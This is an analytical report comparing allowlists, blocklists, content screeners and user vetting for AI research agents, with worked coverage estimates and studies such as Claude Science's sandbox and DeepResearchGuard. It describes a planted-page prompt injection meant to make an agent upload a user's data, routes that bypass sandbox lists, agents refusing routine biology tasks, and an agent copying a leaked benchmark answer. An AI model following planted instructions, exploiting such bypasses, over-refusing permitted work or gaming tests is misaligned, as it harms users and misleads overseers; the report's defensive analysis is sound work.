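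### For a blocklist: approved lists favour the established

People build an allowlist from the sources they already know. A developer in Boston will probably think of the *New England Journal of Medicine* before LILACS, a database of health research from Latin America and the Caribbean, which Cochrane suggests reviewers consider. Licensing also favors large publishers. A single agreement with Wiley brought OpenEvidence hundreds of journals and books, while a small society that publishes one journal in Portuguese would need its own agreement. New fields are also at a disadvantage, because their early results often appear in conference abstracts, preprints and theses before the fields have journals.

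A blocklist doesn't make the search neutral. A search engine may still rank English pages and famous sites first, and an agent that reads only the top ten results may never see the Brazilian study. But a query in Portuguese may bring the low-ranked study to the top, whereas no query will find it if its host is missing from an allowlist.

Allowlist supporters can reply that such gaps are easy to fix, since one entry for LILACS would give access to an index of a whole region's research. However, the full papers may be on other hosts, each of which would need its own entry. The larger difficulty is that someone has to notice that LILACS is missing.

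### For a blocklist: nobody notices a missing page

When a filter hides a page that the agent needed, the agent writes its report from what remains, and the report may look complete. Blocklist supporters worry about this more than about a bad page getting through, because a reader can at least follow the citation to a bad page and judge the source.

Saltzer and Schroeder argued almost the opposite, that people quickly detect a system that wrongly refuses access, whereas one that wrongly allows it can go unnoticed in normal use. They were thinking of computer users, who know which file they want and will complain if they can't open it. The fetch step is much like this because a refused page produces an error. At the search step, nobody has asked for the hidden page by name, and the results don't show that it is missing. Their argument therefore applies to refusals at the fetch step but not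 at the search step, where an allowlist does most of its filtering.

Sedgewick and colleagues describe a partial solution that software administrators use, an audit mode in which programs outside the allowlist still run but the system records them, so that an organisation can adjust the list before enforcing it. A developer could adapt this by sending each query twice, with and without the allowlist, giving the model only the approved results and saving the others for a person to read. The record would omit any pages that the agent would have found by reading the saved results and following their links, which may be where the unexpected sources are.

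Pages that either kind of list wrongly admits can be just as hard to notice as pages it wrongly excludes. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, agents often endorsed a false document that looked credible, and a busy scientist may not check every citation.

### Four questions of fact

Much of this disagreement depends on how much an allowlist reduces an agent's research capability and how many hazards a blocklist lets through, both of which researchers can measure. If an agent with a modest allowlist answers as well as one with the whole web, the argument that useful sources are scattered becomes much weaker for tasks of that kind. Ranum's argument implies that a blocklist will miss many hazards, at least where an opponent can keep making new pages. The comparison with a casino holds only if the blocklist misses few.

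The choice also depends on how many hazards remain inside trusted sources, because the more there are, the less safety an allowlist gives in return for the lost coverage. The last factor is how much work each list takes to maintain. Ranum thought that "even a simpleton" could keep track of the good programs on one computer, and Nachenberg thought it nearly impossible for a company, but both were discussing software rather than the places where scientists publish.

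## Designs that combine both lists

A third view is that each kind of action needs its own rule because the risks differ, whereas the arguments for each list mostly assume that a developer chooses once for the whole agent. Reading a page can mislead the agent or give it dangerous information. Running code can install someone else's software, and an upload can send a laboratory's unpublished data to a stranger. A developer who takes this view can leave reading fairly open, since scientific sources are scattered, and restrict code and uploads much more tightly.

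### One task in Claude Science

Claude Science, an app that Anthropic launched in June 2026, combines both lists. A scientist describes an analysis in plain language, and Claude searches the literature, writes and runs code, and saves the results. The code runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the scientist's computer where the app controls which sites the code can contact.

Suppose a geneticist asks whether a rare variant of a heart-muscle gene is more common in Finland than elsewhere. Claude starts by searching the literature. Anthropic's *Network requirements* names the services the app uses for this, including PubMed, Semantic Scholar and Crossref. This is a very short allowlist, but the services on it index papers from thousands of publishers.

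To read a paper in full, the app queries Unpaywall, a service that locates open-access copies, and downloads the paper from wherever a copy is hosted, such as a journal, a preprint server or a university repository. The app doesn't restrict this step with a domain list. Some institutions have firewalls that allow only listed hosts, and Anthropic tells them to "expect retrieval of some full-text copies to fail". With this warning, Anthropic concedes that nobody can list every host of open papers in advance, though it uses an allowlist elsewhere in the same app.

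Claude then needs figures on how common the variant is. It writes code to download them from gnomAD, a large database of human genetic variants, and from FinnGen, a Finnish one. Both are on the sandbox's allowlist, which in July 2026 had 56 entries for research databases, plus the hosts that supply software packages. If the analysis also needs a table from a laboratory's own website, Claude asks the geneticist to approve that site. Asking for approval is more practical here than in a web search, because code usually contacts far fewer unfamiliar sites.

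Suppose a planted page contains an instruction for Claude to post the geneticist's data on a public text-sharing site. The sandbox has a fixed blocklist of destinations commonly used to move data out of an organisation. It covers anonymous upload and text-sharing services, chat addresses that accept data without an account, and tunnels that open a computer to outsiders. A blocked domain stays blocked even if someone has added it to the allowlist, so a tired or deceived user cannot permit access to it.

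The blocklist also covers some cloud storage addresses. At `s3.amazonaws.com`, many Amazon customers share one domain and only the path identifies whose storage it is, so filtering by domain can't separate the laboratory's storage from an attacker's. The sandbox blocks that address, but a user can approve storage that has its own hostname. The sandbox also blocks Google's equivalent, `storage.googleapis.com`, but the app itself contacts that address to check for updates.

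### Who can change each list

| Action | Sites within reach | Who can change this |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the literature | A few named services | Only Anthropic |
| Downloading full text | Any host with an open copy | The app has no list, but a firewall can block hosts |
| Running code | Package hosts, research databases and approved additions | Each user by default, or the organisation |
| Sending data from code | The same sites, minus the blocklist | Users and administrators can block more sites but can't unblock Anthropic's |

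An organisation can take over the code allowlist from its users, who can then see the list but not add to it. Anthropic allows up to 600 domains on such a list. If the sandbox can't start on a computer the organisation controls, the app pauses new sessions so that they don't run with unfiltered network access.

Claude can also reach sources by routes that these lists don't control. It can run jobs on a remote machine, such as a university's computing cluster, and those jobs use that machine's own network. The app also has a general web search tool, which is on by default. Anthropic's *Configuration file reference* gives a setting that turns the tool off but none that limits it to chosen sites.

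The code allowlist includes GitHub because many software packages come from there, but anyone can upload to GitHub. Anthropic warns in its documentation for a related product, Claude Code, that allowing a domain as broad as `github.com` may let data leak out, and that the filter doesn't inspect traffic to the sites it allows.

Anthropic documents all of these lists as network security and data protection, and none of them filters dual-use content. Claude could still find and read a dual-use preprint on bioRxiv, because bioRxiv is an approved host. The lists don't keep out false papers either, but they limit the damage an agent can do after reading one. A false paper could still convince Claude that the variant is harmless, but hidden instructions to send the geneticist's data outside the sandbox would be much harder to follow.

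### Screening each page by its content

Another program can check the text of each page before the agent uses it. This could catch a bad page on a good host, which a domain list cannot do.

*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou et al., 2025) describes DeepResearchGuard, which uses a language model to check four stages of a run: the user's request, the research plan, the retrieved sources and the final report. At the source stage, it looks for warning signs in the web address, such as a link shortener or a numerical IP address, then checks the text for malware, scams, instructions for crimes and unsupported news. It also rates each source from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, authority and timeliness.

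A source that fails the check gets the lowest score and a warning tag, but it still goes to the model that writes the report. Huang and colleagues keep these sources because their address rules can raise false alarms. One rule flags any address longer than 54 characters, and many journal articles have addresses that long. Keeping the sources is risky, since ranking a false document low did little to protect the agents that Zhu and colleagues tested. A warning tag may work better than a low rank, but the experiments don't isolate its effect.

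To test the source check, the team had a model rewrite retrieved pages as phishing, malware and scam pages while leaving their addresses unchanged. The screener detected only 11% to 35% of cases, depending on the model and the measure, and did best with GPT-5. The rewritten pages were openly malicious, with urgent titles and harmful instructions from the first sentences, so a subtly false paper would probably be harder to catch. The test did not include dual-use science.

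The system as a whole did better. Across five models, the share of cases it handled safely rose by an average of 16.5 percentage points. The team then added the checks one at a time to a system running on o4-mini, an OpenAI model:

| Checks in use | Cases handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 13.7% |
| Request | 45.1% | 6.4% |
| Request and plan | 48.4% | 6.5% |
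| Request, plan and sources | 50.1% | 6.8% |
| All four | 53.7% | 6.5% |

Checking the request added almost 13 points, while checking the sources added less than 2. This gap is partly due to the benchmark, since many of its 828 requests are harmful in themselves. An agent that had an honest user but came across a planted page would depend much more on the source check, which is the weakest part of the system.

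### The cost of reading everything twice

The full set of checks added 4.8 to 7.3 minutes to each query. With GPT-4o, the average time rose from 3.0 to 7.8 minutes. The source check used about 9,800 tokens on average, roughly half the total for all four checks, because web pages are long.

People also reviewed 45 to 94 of the system's decisions in each run of 828 queries, most often decisions about a source, and each source took about 53 seconds. They overruled the system only once or twice per run. However, the system referred only low-confidence decisions to them, so they never saw a bad page that the screener had confidently passed.

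Huang and colleagues reply that another five to seven minutes is acceptable because a research report already takes several minutes and people often rely on it for important work. For urgent work, they suggest checking only the request and the final report, which would save time but remove the page screening.

A developer could instead use an allowlist to decide which pages to screen, letting approved hosts through and checking only the rest. This is a reasonable defense against planted text, but it would leave dual-use papers in approved journals and preprint servers unscreened.

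### False alarms on ordinary biology

A screener for dual-use content has to distinguish dangerous biology from ordinary biology, though the two share much of their vocabulary. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, measured how badly this can fail. Their system filters training data, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, checks users' prompts and the model's answers, and attacks itself to find weaknesses, but it doesn't screen retrieved pages.

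The checks on prompts and answers can combine keywords, near matches to them, similar meanings, long DNA or protein sequences, and resemblance to sequences from known pathogens. Meng and Zhang tested three keyword lists of increasing length on 30 harmful and 30 safe prompts. The shortest list missed 17 harmful prompts and blocked 1 safe one. The middle list missed 12 and blocked 2, and the longest missed 8 and blocked 13.

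These rates allow a rough estimate of what screening could add to a blocklist. Take the invented task with 20 needed pages and 200 hazardous ones, where the blocklist reached 19 and 80 of them. Assume that all the hazardous pages are dual-use biology and that the screener makes errors on pages at the same rate as on prompts. Then

coverage after screening = coverage × (1 − false alarm rate)

exposure after screening = exposure × miss rate

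| Sources within reach | Coverage | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 95% | 40% |
| Blocklist and shortest keyword list | 92% | 23% |
| Blocklist and middle keyword list | 89% | 16% |
| Blocklist and longest keyword list | 54% | 11% |
| Allowlist alone | 70% | 15% |

With the middle list, the blocklist has almost the same exposure as the allowlist and much better coverage. This is a strong case for combining the two methods only if the error rates carry over from prompts to pages. They probably don't, because a paper is far longer than a prompt and has many more chances to contain a listed word. The middle list's false alarm rate was also measured on only 30 safe prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 22%.

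Meng and Zhang's work on training data gives a better idea of what happens with real papers. They ran the three lists over CORD-19, a large collection of coronavirus research. The shortest list removed 0.46% of the entries, the middle list 20.87% and the longest 70.40%. They didn't label which papers were dangerous, but it is unlikely that a fifth of coronavirus research is. If nearly all of the papers removed by the middle list were harmless, coverage in the example would fall to about 75%, only slightly better than the allowlist's 70%. The loss would be much smaller for a question about leaf fall, because the keywords would rarely appear.

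A more capable screener doesn't necessarily solve the problem. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 agents, each a combination of a model and the software that runs it, on 61 routine biology tasks and 46 that conceal a hazard. The agents refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Most refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones.

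Combinations that refused more of the hazardous tasks also refused more of the routine ones (a correlation of 0.91), which LatchBio attributes to the wording of the tasks. The routine tasks were full of terms like "pathogen" and "immune evasion", while the people who wrote the hazardous ones had avoided obvious warning words. A page screener that relied on wording could likewise block a paper on flu vaccines and miss a hazard in a protein structure file.

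Developers can reduce false alarms and make each one less disruptive. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, Opus 5, instead of refusing them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained filter sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. The new filter still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so at that point Anthropic did not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research. The improvement mostly helped students and people with everyday health questions.

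### Wider access for vetted users

Some requests and pages are acceptable for one person and risky for another, so even a better filter can't decide those cases from the text alone. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes combining content analysis with verified facts about the user, such as an identity check, an institutional affiliation or a government certificate. A user can easily claim in a chat to be a virologist, but an official certificate is harder to fake. The content analysis identifies what kind of material a request involves, and the user's verified status determines whether they may have it.

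AI companies have begun to offer this kind of access. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls and what it intends to do. The models can then give these institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but still block material associated with weapons. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program likewise gives life science professionals access to models with looser biology safeguards.

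Both programmes change what the model will answer but don't set source lists. A developer could use the same vetting to decide which sources each user's agent can read, much as O'Brien and colleagues suggest for databases of dual-use material. Claude Science doesn't yet make this easy, because its network allowlist applies to everyone in an organisation, though a large organisation can limit eight of the app's features to people in certain roles.

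Vetting establishes who someone is more reliably than what they will do. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* (2026) describes a researcher who asked Claude for help with a grant proposal to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and more dangerous. Anthropic blocked the request even though such work can contribute to vaccines. Supporters of vetting can accept that decision, since OpenAI's programme also has a limit that applies to every approved user.

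Critics say allowlists favour established institutions, and vetting does too. A university with a biosafety office and a service agreement can apply to OpenAI's programme, but an independent scientist or a small laboratory may have neither. Vetting also doesn't protect against planted text, because a false paper can mislead a verified professor's agent as easily as anyone else's.

### More parts to maintain

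A design with two lists, a screener and a register of approved users can fail in more ways than a single list. In Claude Science, for example, an organisation automatically receives any domains that Anthropic adds in later versions until it edits its allowlist. After the first edit, new domains stay off until an administrator turns them on, so one small edit can leave the list increasingly out of date.

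Defenders of combined designs can answer that Anthropic maintains the blocklist for all its customers, so an organisation only has to decide on its own exceptions. Mistakes also do less damage when a second control covers the same route. If a user approves a text-sharing site that is on the blocklist, the sandbox still blocks the connection.

This answer works only where more than one control applies. A job on a remote cluster bypasses both of the sandbox's lists. Both lists also let through dual-use papers on approved hosts, so a developer who wants to keep those papers from the agent has to rely on the screener alone.

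## How much research capability an allowlist costs

An allowlist improves an agent's answers by removing distracting pages and worsens them by removing pages the agent needed. Most experiments measure only one of these effects, so estimating the net loss of capability on a particular task means combining results from several experiments.

### The neurology test

In the most direct test, Masanneck and colleagues put 130 neurology questions to three search assistants from Perplexity. Half the questions were factual, and half were about what to do for a described patient. Each assistant answered every question four times with the open web and four times with an allowlist of two domains: `aan.com`, the site of the American Academy of Neurology (AAN), and `neurology.org`, which hosts its journals. Two neurologists graded each answer as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which assistant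 or setting had produced it, and a third settled disagreements.

| Assistant | Correct, open web | Correct, two allowed domains | Fall in faulty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% | 45% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% | 39% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% | 42% |

OpenEvidence got 82% right.

Sonar gained 18 points and the two stronger assistants only 8, but the stronger assistants had fewer mistakes to correct. Relative to the number of inaccurate and wrong answers each gave without it, the allowlist helped all three about equally (last column), so the smaller gain doesn't show that better models need an allowlist less. Sonar gave about a third fewer wrong answers, while the stronger assistants mostly turned inaccurate answers into correct ones and were wrong almost as often as before.

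The main limitation is that the team wrote the questions from AAN guidelines, which the AAN publishes on its own site and often in its journals. The allowlist therefore included nearly everything the assistants needed. The test shows how much they gained from excluding unhelpful sources, but it can't show how much they would lose if the allowlist also excluded a source they needed.

Masanneck and colleagues accept that this match may have contributed to the gains, but reply that they paraphrased some of the material, that no assistant came close to a perfect score, and that OpenEvidence did about as well with a much wider collection. The comparison with OpenEvidence is weaker than it looks, because OpenEvidence scored 82%, about the same as the two stronger assistants on the open web. Masanneck and colleagues propose a better test that would keep the American questions but allow only European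 guidelines, to show what happens when a list is reputable but lacks the right source.

The test, run in March 2025, also used old models. Sonar and Sonar-Pro were then based on Llama 3.3 70B, and Sonar-Reasoning-Pro on DeepSeek-R1. Current models may be better at ignoring poor sources. The results showed some sign of this. Sonar did worse when it cited a blog, news site or general health portal, but source quality made no significant difference to Sonar-Reasoning-Pro's performance.

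The same group later put the 130 questions to Prof. Valmed, the certified medical tool, which answers from its own curated database. It got 76.2% right (Kirschner, Epping and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating the First CE-Marked LLM-Based Chatbot for Evidence-Based Neurology*), which is close to Sonar's score with the allowlist and significantly worse than Sonar-Reasoning-Pro's score with it. They didn't repeat the comparison between open and restricted search, so this isn't a replication, but it suggests that a curated collection can't make up for a weaker model.

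### How much noise can cost

Other experiments help explain why removing pages can improve answers. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SealQA*, wrote questions for which a Google search returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. On a set of 254 questions, DeepSeek-R1 got 22.4% right from memory but 11.0% when the team pasted search results into its prompt. GPT-5, however, improved from 37.8% to 63.8% with ChatGPT's built-in search.

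Some of that contrast comes from how the models search. GPT-4.1 scored 15.0% from memory, 14.6% with pasted search results and 20.5% with the built-in search. An agent that chooses its own queries can discard bad results and search again, so it probably gains less from an allowlist than a model that receives a single batch. GPT-5's score may also be too high, because the team tested it after publishing the questions and it could have found the answers online.

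Pham and colleagues then gave the models only pages that supported the right answer, which amounts to a perfect allowlist for each question. GPT-4.1's score rose from 20.5% to 48.0%. Five researchers also improved, from an average of 38.8% with Google to 50.4% after receiving five pages per question, one with the answer and four that conflicted with it or misled. Nobody could write such a list without already knowing the answer, so these scores are closer to an upper limit than to what a real allowlist would achieve. GPT-4.1 still failed on more than half the questions when it had the right page, and no list can fix those failures.

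In another test, the team mixed one useful page with a growing number of distractors. When the useful page came first, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 24.0% with 12 distractors to 3.9% with 30, while the newer GPT-4.1 mini's score fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%. If later models have kept improving in this way, removing noise now helps less than the neurology test suggests.

### A fixed collection of papers against the web

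An allowlist of scientific databases confines the agent to a more or less fixed collection of papers. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme version of this in *SAGE*. They wrote 1,200 questions across computer science, natural science, healthcare and the humanities, and built a collection of about 40,000 to 50,000 open-access papers for each field. For half the questions, the agent had to identify one paper from clues such as its number of authors, a detail in a figure and the references it shared with another paper. For the rest, it had to find background reading on a research topic.

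They ran DR Tulu, an open-source research agent, first with web search and then with several search programs that covered only the collection:

| What DR Tulu searched | Target paper found | Score on background reading |
|---|---|---|
| The web | 42.0% | 17.4% |
| Collection, BM25, ten results per search | 81.2% | 30.7% |
| Collection, gte-Qwen, ten results per search | 63.0% | 33.0% |
| Collection, ReasonIR, five results per search | 38.7% | 17.3% |

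BM25 is a decades-old method that ranks papers by how well their words match the query. The other two programs use language models to match by meaning. BM25 found the target paper most often because DR Tulu writes queries as strings of keywords, which suit word matching. With ReasonIR and five results per search, the agent did slightly worse than it had on the web. The search engine behind a list can therefore matter as much as the list, and a developer who moves an agent from a good web search to a poor database search could lose all the benefit of cleaner sources.

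As in the neurology test, the collection was certain to contain the answers. Hu and colleagues started each collection with the target papers and the works those papers cited, then added other papers until it was large enough. A real allowlist may not contain the answers, and the agent has to search millions of papers. A stronger agent also had less to gain from the collection, since GPT-5 found 71.7% of the target papers on the open web, not far below DR Tulu's best score with the collection.

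### When the right page is missing

*LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026) tested agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research puzzles that comes with a library of documents. Labels show which documents support each answer, which are irrelevant, and which look relevant but don't help. Fan and colleagues removed all the supporting documents and left the rest, so agents could search as usual but couldn't find anything that confirmed the right answer.

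| Model | No tools | Search without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |

A question counted as solved if the model got it right in at least one of four attempts. Every model did worse with this search tool than with no tool. On the original BrowseComp questions, MiniMax M2.5 solved about 73% when it had tools and the supporting pages were available.

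Fan and colleagues attribute the drop to how the agents search. More than half of the agents' queries came from the model's own guesses, not from anything it had read. When a search failed to confirm a correct guess, the agent often abandoned the guess and followed a misleading document.

The instructions may account for part of the drop. Models without tools were told to commit to their "best educated guess", while the default instructions for models with tools were to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. Guessing also helps when a model needs only one correct answer in four attempts. Some of the lost correct answers may therefore have been lucky guesses that the models no longer made, and a scientist would rather read that the agent found no source than get a lucky guess. An honest "not found" and a confident mistake receive the same score.

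The setup resembles an allowlist that omits the right site, since the search works normally and returns plausible results. But it is harsher than most real cases, so the scores are best read as close to a worst case. The team removed every supporting document, whereas in practice an approved site often has a summary of a missing report. The team also kept the misleading documents, many of which an allowlist of journals would have excluded.

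An agent may not use the right source even when it is on the list. In runs with the full library, when agents retrieved a supporting document, they used it within three rounds less than a third of the time.

### How complete a list has to be

These results allow a rough estimate of how complete an allowlist must be before it improves on the open web. Let c be the share of questions for which the list includes the needed sources, a the agent's accuracy on those questions, and b its accuracy on the others. Then

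accuracy with the allowlist = c × a + (1 − c) × b

If o is the agent's accuracy on the open web, the allowlist does better when

c > (o − b) / (a − b)

The neurology test supplies o and a, since its list had what nearly every question needed. It says nothing about b, so the table tries two values:

| Assistant | Completeness needed if b = 0% | Completeness needed if b = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 77% | 54% |
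| Sonar-Pro | 91% | 83% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 91% | 84% |

A weak model can benefit from an allowlist with considerable gaps, but a stronger model already does well on the open web, so the list has to cover between five in six and nine in ten of its questions to match that performance.

The value of b depends on what the model can recall and on whether it answers from memory when a search fails. It may be fairly high for textbook facts but should be close to zero for recent findings. Fan and colleagues wrote 335 questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days, and every model they tested got fewer than 2% right without search.

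These thresholds are probably too low for a longer list, because the value of a comes from an allowlist of two excellent sites. A list of 200 sites would let some noise back in, which would lower a and raise the completeness needed.

### What scientific databases leave out

Medical librarians have spent years measuring how much of the literature each database finds, because people writing systematic reviews have to decide how many databases to search. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* (Bramer, Rethlefsen and colleagues, 2017) followed 58 reviews whose searches were all run by the same librarian. The searches found 1,746 of the papers that the reviews eventually included, and about one in six of those turned up in only one database.

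| Databases searched | Papers found | Reviews with every paper found |
|---|---|---|
| Embase | 85.9% | 13.8% |
| Embase and MEDLINE | 92.8% | 24.1% |
| Embase, MEDLINE and Google Scholar | 95.9% | 41.4% |
| Embase, MEDLINE, Google Scholar and Web of Science | 98.3% | 74.1% |

These percentages leave out another 84 papers that the reviewers found by other means, such as checking reference lists or asking researchers.

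A search can miss a paper that the database holds, so these figures reflect both coverage and search quality. *Analyzing the Utility of Openalex to Identify Studies for Systematic Reviews* (Stansfield, Dehdarirad and colleagues, 2025) measures the two separately for OpenAlex, a very large free index of research. The distinction matters because a longer allowlist helps only with papers that the sites already approved don't hold.

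Tests of Elicit, an AI tool that searches the Semantic Scholar index, show how easily people could mistake weak searching for gaps in an index. In *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search* (2025), Elicit found only 26 of the 106 papers included in four glaucoma reviews. For one of the reviews, it found 15 of 30 papers with an ordinary query and none with a query in librarians' formal search syntax, though the index was the same. In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (2025), it found relevant studies missing from each of the four reviews tested. Semantic Scholar indexes more than 126 million articles, so weak searching probably explains more of the glaucoma result than gaps in the index do.

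Coverage also depends on the kind of literature. *The optimal approach for retrieving systematic reviews* (2024) found about 94% of 2,276 published systematic reviews in each of three databases. For interviews and other qualitative research on diabetes, *Database selection and data gathering methods in systematic reviews of qualitative research* (2021) reports coverage from 39% in PsycINFO, a psychology database, to 97% in Google Scholar. MEDLINE and PubMed together held 87%.

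These studies are somewhat reassuring about leaving out regional databases. Bramer and colleagues sometimes searched LILACS, the Latin American database, and it never produced a paper that the other databases had missed. However, their reviews all came from one hospital in Rotterdam, and LILACS could turn up papers the others miss on a question about rural clinics in Brazil.

Missing papers don't always change the answer. *The contribution of databases to the results of systematic reviews* (Hartling, Featherstone and colleagues, 2016) repeated 129 Cochrane meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, using only the trials in certain databases. MEDLINE held an average of 85% of the trials on respiratory infections, 92% on infectious diseases and 75% on developmental and psychosocial problems. With MEDLINE and Embase together, statistical significance stayed the same in 53 of 55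 respiratory analyses. The estimated effect changed in 12 analyses, usually by less than 20%, and the changes didn't consistently favour or disfavour the treatment.

These studies are good evidence that an agent with a short allowlist can correctly judge whether a well-studied treatment works. But the agent may find a paper in an index and be unable to read it, because many databases hold only abstracts and the allowlist can block the site that hosts the full text. The agent will then miss any dose or side effect reported only in the full paper, and these studies don't measure how often that happens.

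### Why questions with many sources suffer more

A list that covers 90% of sources sounds nearly complete, but its gaps add up when a question needs several of them. If the list covers each source with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it covers all n sources is p^n. With p = 0.9 and five sources,

0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

so the agent would lack at least one source for about 41% of such questions.

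| Sources needed | 90% of sources covered | 95% covered | 98% covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 82% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 67% |

For Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, the break-even point was as high as 91%. To include every source needed for 91% of five-source questions, an allowlist must cover about 98% of individual sources. In the study by Bramer and colleagues, only the combination of four databases reached that coverage.

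The losses are greater when each source leads to the next. Suppose the agent can find the second paper only through the first, the third only through the second, and so on. One gap then cuts off everything after it. With 90% coverage, the agent reaches an average of

0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^4 + 0.9^5 ≈ 3.7

of the five papers, compared with 4.5 if it could search for each one separately. Real agents often have another way to the later papers, so the true figure should lie somewhere in between. References alone are an unreliable route. *Automated citation searching in systematic review production* (2025) simulated a program that followed citations through OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and even its best runs found more than half of the included papers in only 10 of 27 reviews.

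Duplication works in the agent's favour. If either of two sources would do and the list covers each with probability 0.9, the chance that it covers at least one is

1 − 0.1^2 = 0.99

If each source independently had a 90% chance of being on the allowlist, an agent that needed five facts, each available from two sources, would be able to find all five about 95% of the time. An allowlist can omit most of the sources that give a drug's standard dose without harm, because the dose appears in many places. But if one laboratory published a measurement once, an agent can't find it when the allowlist omits that source.

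Assuming independence is too pessimistic, because papers on one subject tend to be in the same journals and databases. The reviews that Bramer and colleagues studied averaged about 30 papers. If Embase had found each paper independently with probability 0.859, it would have found all 30 about 1% of the time, but it found every paper in 14% of the reviews. For the four databases together, the same calculation gives 60%, but the actual figure was 74%. The difference is partly because the reviews varied in size and short ones are easier to cover completely. Still, Embase alone found 86% of papers overall but missed at least one in 86% of reviews.

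### Tasks that gain and tasks that lose

An allowlist is most likely to improve answers when a recognised body has published the answer and the web is full of poorer versions of it, as with treatment guidelines, drug labels and reference values. The gain should be larger for a cheap model than for a leading one. An allowlist can also help an agent find a particular paper, provided the approved databases contain it and have good search tools.

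An allowlist that excludes several trials of a well-studied treatment may make little difference to the conclusion of an overview. The same list would be a poor choice for a systematic review of that treatment, where missing a trial is a failure even if it doesn't change the result.

Allowlists are riskier for unconventional subjects. Two of the analyses that Hartling and colleagues repeated lost all their trials when the team used only MEDLINE and BIOSIS, a life sciences database. One covered a homeopathic flu remedy and the other Chinese medicinal herbs for flu. An agent with that allowlist could easily report that nobody had tested either treatment. Bramer and colleagues describe a review of meditation and relaxation therapy for which the standard medical databases missed 2 of 11 papers, one of them in the *Indian Journal of Positive Psychology*.

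An allowlist also makes new findings harder to reach, since the model didn't learn them in training and other sites may not have repeated them yet. Including preprint servers and live databases would reduce this loss for fields that use them.

The largest losses are likely when a question needs several different kinds of source. The question about street lamps and leaf fall needed a journal article, a satellite dataset and a city's tree inventory. Suppose an allowlist built for ecologists has a 95% chance of including the journal, an 80% chance of including the data archive and a 20% chance of including the city's website. It covers 65% of the sources on average, but the chance that the agent can reach all three is only

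0.95 × 0.80 × 0.20 ≈ 0.15

or 15%. Adding more journals would hardly change this, because even a certain 100% for the journal would raise the result only to 16%. Adding the city's website would raise it to 76%, but the developer would have to know beforehand that someone was going to ask about that city's trees.

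## What a blocklist catches and what it lets through

People who test research agents often let them search the web but block sites that contain the test's questions and answers. An agent that finds these can copy an answer instead of working it out, which testers call search-time contamination. These tests are useful for measuring how well a blocklist works, because the testers have a copy of everything they want to hide and can search the agent's log for it.

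### Answer sets on Hugging Face

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three of Perplexity's search assistants on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard questions written by experts, SimpleQA has questions with short factual answers, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. Copies of all three are on Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets and models. The team counted a question as contaminated if the assistant retrieved a Hugging Face address containing the benchmark's name.

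| Benchmark | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| GPQA | 2.3% | 1.9% | 4.2% |

The official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA require permission to open, but other users had uploaded unrestricted copies. Some of those users had removed the marker text that helps developers keep test data out of training. In one run, Sonar Deep Research calculated an answer, found a different one in one of these copies, and switched to it.

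When the team then blocked Hugging Face and repeated the contaminated questions, accuracy fell by about 15%. This is better evidence than comparing contaminated questions with clean ones, which may differ in difficulty. On GPQA, accuracy was no higher on contaminated questions than on the others, yet Sonar Deep Research did worse on the contaminated ones once it lost access to the site.

The effect on a whole benchmark is small. If the fall was 15 percentage points, then on Humanity's Last Exam it comes to

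0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5 points

on the total score. For comparison, OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by 2.2 points on that benchmark.

The pages that the blocklist let through are harder to identify. Han and colleagues ran the full benchmarks under several search settings. On Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, blocking Hugging Face lowered accuracy far less than turning search off did. Most of the useful pages were therefore on other sites, and some of those may also have contained leaked answers. When the team allowed only pages dated before each benchmark's release, scores on these two benchmarks were lower than with unrestricted search. The drop could come from losing later copies of the benchmarks and papers that quote sample questions, or from losing legitimate new pages. The date filter can also miss pages that lack a date.

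Han and colleagues conclude that filtering out a set of addresses isn't enough and recommend several layers of checks. Their 3% figure applies to Perplexity's assistants in mid-2025. They also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Those agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, possibly because their search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews, so the same blocklist would have made little difference to them.

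### Answers on exam and study sites

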